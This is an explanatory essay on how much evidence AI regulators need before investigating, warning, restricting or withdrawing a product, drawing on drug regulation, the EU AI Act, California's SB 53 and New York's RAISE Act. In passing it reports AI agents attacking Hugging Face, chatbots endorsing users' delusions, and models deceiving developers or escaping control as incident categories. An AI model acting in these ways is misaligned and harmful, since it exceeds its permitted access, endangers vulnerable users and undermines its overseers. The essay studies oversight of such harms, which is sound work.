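Waymo's record shows how much harm waiting for proof can cause. If a regulator had kept its cars off the road until data on deaths had shown them to be safe, and people had driven the same 220.6 million miles, there would have been about 47 more crashes with a death or serious injury. The regulator could not have known this in advance, which is a reason to allow small trials and measure the results.

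False alarms are a weaker objection to acting when the action imposes little burden. Suppose regulators suspect 100 harms, of which only ten are real. If each action costs $1 million and prevents $50 million in losses when the harm is real, acting on all 100 costs $100 million and prevents $500 million in losses, even though 90% of the alarms are false. If each action costs $10 million, the total cost is $1 billion, which exceeds the losses prevented. Frequent warnings also become less effective because people learn to ignore them.

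Some false alarms also deprive people of something useful. Bendectin was a common drug for morning sickness, and its maker stopped selling it in 1983 while facing lawsuits that claimed it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect. American women had no approved version until 2013, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again approved the same combination of ingredients.

Rules can also outlast the theory behind them. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a mechanism that does not operate in people, but Congress did not remove the requirement until 2000.

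Legislators can reduce this risk by giving rules an end date. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft federal AI bill whose audit and transparency requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An end date is less suitable for a harm that takes twenty years to appear, since the rule might expire before anyone could tell whether it was needed.

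### Who should have to prove what

The company that makes an AI system usually holds the best evidence about it, including usage logs, test results and records of changes. If critics must prove harm before anyone can demand this evidence, the company can stop them from proving it by keeping the evidence private.

A company's silence about its test results can be evidence of harm. Suppose an outsider thinks a harm is 20% likely and knows that a company has tested for it but published nothing. If companies publish 90% of reassuring results but only 20% of alarming ones, silence is eight times as likely after an alarming result, and her estimate should rise to 67%. If she doesn't know whether the company ran the test, and only half of companies do, her estimate should rise only to 29%. A company that never tests therefore attracts less suspicion than one that is known to have tested and hides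 the result.

Lawyers give companies another reason not to look for faults. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault may later help someone suing the company. They argue that companies will keep suppressing such records unless the law requires companies to keep them. If every company must test its systems and keep the results, none gains an advantage over its competitors by staying ignorant.

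A rule that developers must prove their systems safe is impossible to satisfy if "safe" means no harm at all, so a regulator has to set a maximum rate of harm. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 representative conversations in which that answer never appears. A large company could afford that test, but a small one might not.

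Developers and those who want restrictions can therefore reasonably share the burden of proof. Developers should have to produce evidence about exposure, tests and incidents, in proportion to how many people use their systems. Whoever wants a restriction with serious drawbacks should have to show that the harm it would prevent outweighs them. If a developer withholds evidence that it could easily provide, the regulator should be free to assume it is unfavourable.

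### What medicine regulators require

Drug regulation already uses different standards of evidence for different actions. US rules require a manufacturer to add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if nobody has definitely established the cause. A signal in adverse event reports is normally a reason to investigate before acting.

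Withdrawing a drug's approval requires more evidence. The FDA must find that the evidence shows the drug to be unsafe or that, given new evidence, it is no longer shown to be safe. The manufacturer has a right to a hearing, but if the danger is imminent, the government can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. European regulators can suspend or revoke approval when a drug's risks outweigh its benefits.

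The painkiller Vioxx reached these stages at different times. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on the painkiller naproxen. Vioxx might have caused the extra heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented some, and the trial had no placebo group to distinguish between these explanations. In 2002 Merck, the maker of Vioxx, added the findings to the drug's label.

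Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial in which 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Critics argued that pooling the earlier trials would have justified withdrawal several years sooner. Withdrawal should also have required less evidence because patients could take other painkillers, so losing Vioxx would harm them less.

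AI regulators cannot simply copy these rules. A drug company has to run trials before selling its product, so regulators start with a measured benefit and a list of known side effects. Most countries don't require chatbot developers to run such trials, so a regulator who wanted to compare risks and benefits would first have to obtain the data.

### Laws that compel evidence

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to monitor them after sale. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, Spain's AI regulator expects this monitoring to include performance indicators, logs, automatic alerts and regular tests. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two providers could reach different conclusions from the same records.

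Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* lists what counts:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link or found one reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of it, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for some of the most serious cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. Requiring only a reasonably likely link is sensible, because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early report.

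Articles 72 and 73 have had little effect so far. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists severe harm to mental health, deaths and major security breaches among the serious incidents the code covers. Companies that follow the code also agree to track relevant information before an incident occurs, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

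OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, think the incident was reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires them to publish basic information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines such a risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than a billion dollars of property, through specified causes such as a cyberattack or a model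 escaping control.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state of California within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary each year. Outside researchers will therefore learn something about the number of incidents, but perhaps not enough to study their causes.

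New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues say both state laws cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require incidents to be made public.

Congress may change this. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by the start of December 2026.

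There is little evidence yet on whether monitoring duties work. Mumtaz and colleagues searched 480 public incidents for signs of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act describes, and found none in 77.1%. Among incidents that companies had detected internally, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they judged compliance partly by how the incident was detected, which explains much of that gap. Many of the incidents also happened before the Act or outside Europe, and public reports may leave out monitoring that took place.

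### What the definitions of an incident miss

| Law | Status, December 2026 | Rare harm | Diffuse harm | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Postponed | Covered if the provider sees a likely link | Mostly missed | Discrimination covered, but only if the provider discovers it |
| AI Act, Article 55, as the code explains it | Applies | Deaths and severe mental harm covered if the provider sees a link | Mostly missed | Covered only if severe and discovered |
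| SB 53 | Applies | Most individual deaths missed | Missed | Some deception of the developer covered |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Mostly missed unless catastrophic | Missed | Some security breaches and loss of control covered |

Diffuse harms fit these definitions worst. Three minutes of lost sleep is not a serious injury to anyone, so the video app would have nothing to report even if its users lost five million hours a night. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. Their example is German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Each driver paid slightly more, and no single algorithm was responsible.

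A serious harm can go unreported for a similar reason. If ChatGPT caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, that would be 8,000 cases, fewer than 4% of the new cases among its users. No single case would look reasonably likely to have been caused by ChatGPT unless a transcript made it stand out. A provider could honestly report nothing while its product made thousands of people ill. Only a comparison of rates would reveal the harm, and a duty to report individual incidents does not require providers to make that comparison.

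SB 53 also misses most rare harms that affect one person at a time. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally meet its definition, because it neither involves 50 people nor counts as loss of control of a model under the law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". For example, the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The narrowed categories exclude near misses, which are much more common than disasters and would give regulators earlier warning.

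Hidden harms can't be reported until someone discovers them. An employer's software could unlawfully reject thousands of qualified applicants, but its provider would have nothing to report under Article 73 until somebody compared the results for different groups of applicants. Laws could reveal some of these harms by requiring regular paired audits and by making large services publish exposure figures and rates of harm alongside individual incidents.

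### A proposal for matching evidence to action

The proposed thresholds in the table below come from applying the rule p > C/L to an invented harm whose complete prevention is worth 50. For investigation and disclosure, L is the loss that later action could prevent. Another product would have different costs and therefore different thresholds. A reversible or temporary version of any action would need less evidence. For example, withdrawing a faulty update costs far less than withdrawing the whole product, because users still have the previous version.

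Regulators should set the evidence thresholds for each kind of action before the results arrive, so that neither side can change them afterwards. Risk managers in other industries normally decide what level of risk is acceptable at the planning stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that doing this for the most advanced AI systems would require a stable scientific consensus that does not exist.

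For chatbots and psychosis, the evidence is strong enough to justify investigation, disclosure and a warning to people with a history of psychosis. It also justifies redesigning chatbots so that they stop endorsing delusions, because several tests have found this hazard and most users would lose little from the change. The case for restricting access is weaker, since nobody has compared vulnerable users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and some patients find them helpful. The evidence falls far short of justifying withdrawal.

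| Action | Least evidence it needs | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A signal, a well-documented case, or a mechanism with some independent support | 0.1 | 44 | 0.2% |
| Disclose | Wide exposure and a credible way for serious harm to occur, even if nobody has recorded any | 0.4 | 40 | 1% |
| Warn | Reasonable evidence of a causal link, such as independent cases that fit a tested mechanism | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
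| Redesign | A hazard that tests reproduce, and evidence that it can lead to harm | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Restrict | Evidence from a comparison group that identifiable people are at risk, and an estimate of how many | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| Withdraw | Strong evidence from independent sources that the harm exceeds the benefits and that milder measures would not be enough | 40 | 50 | 80% |
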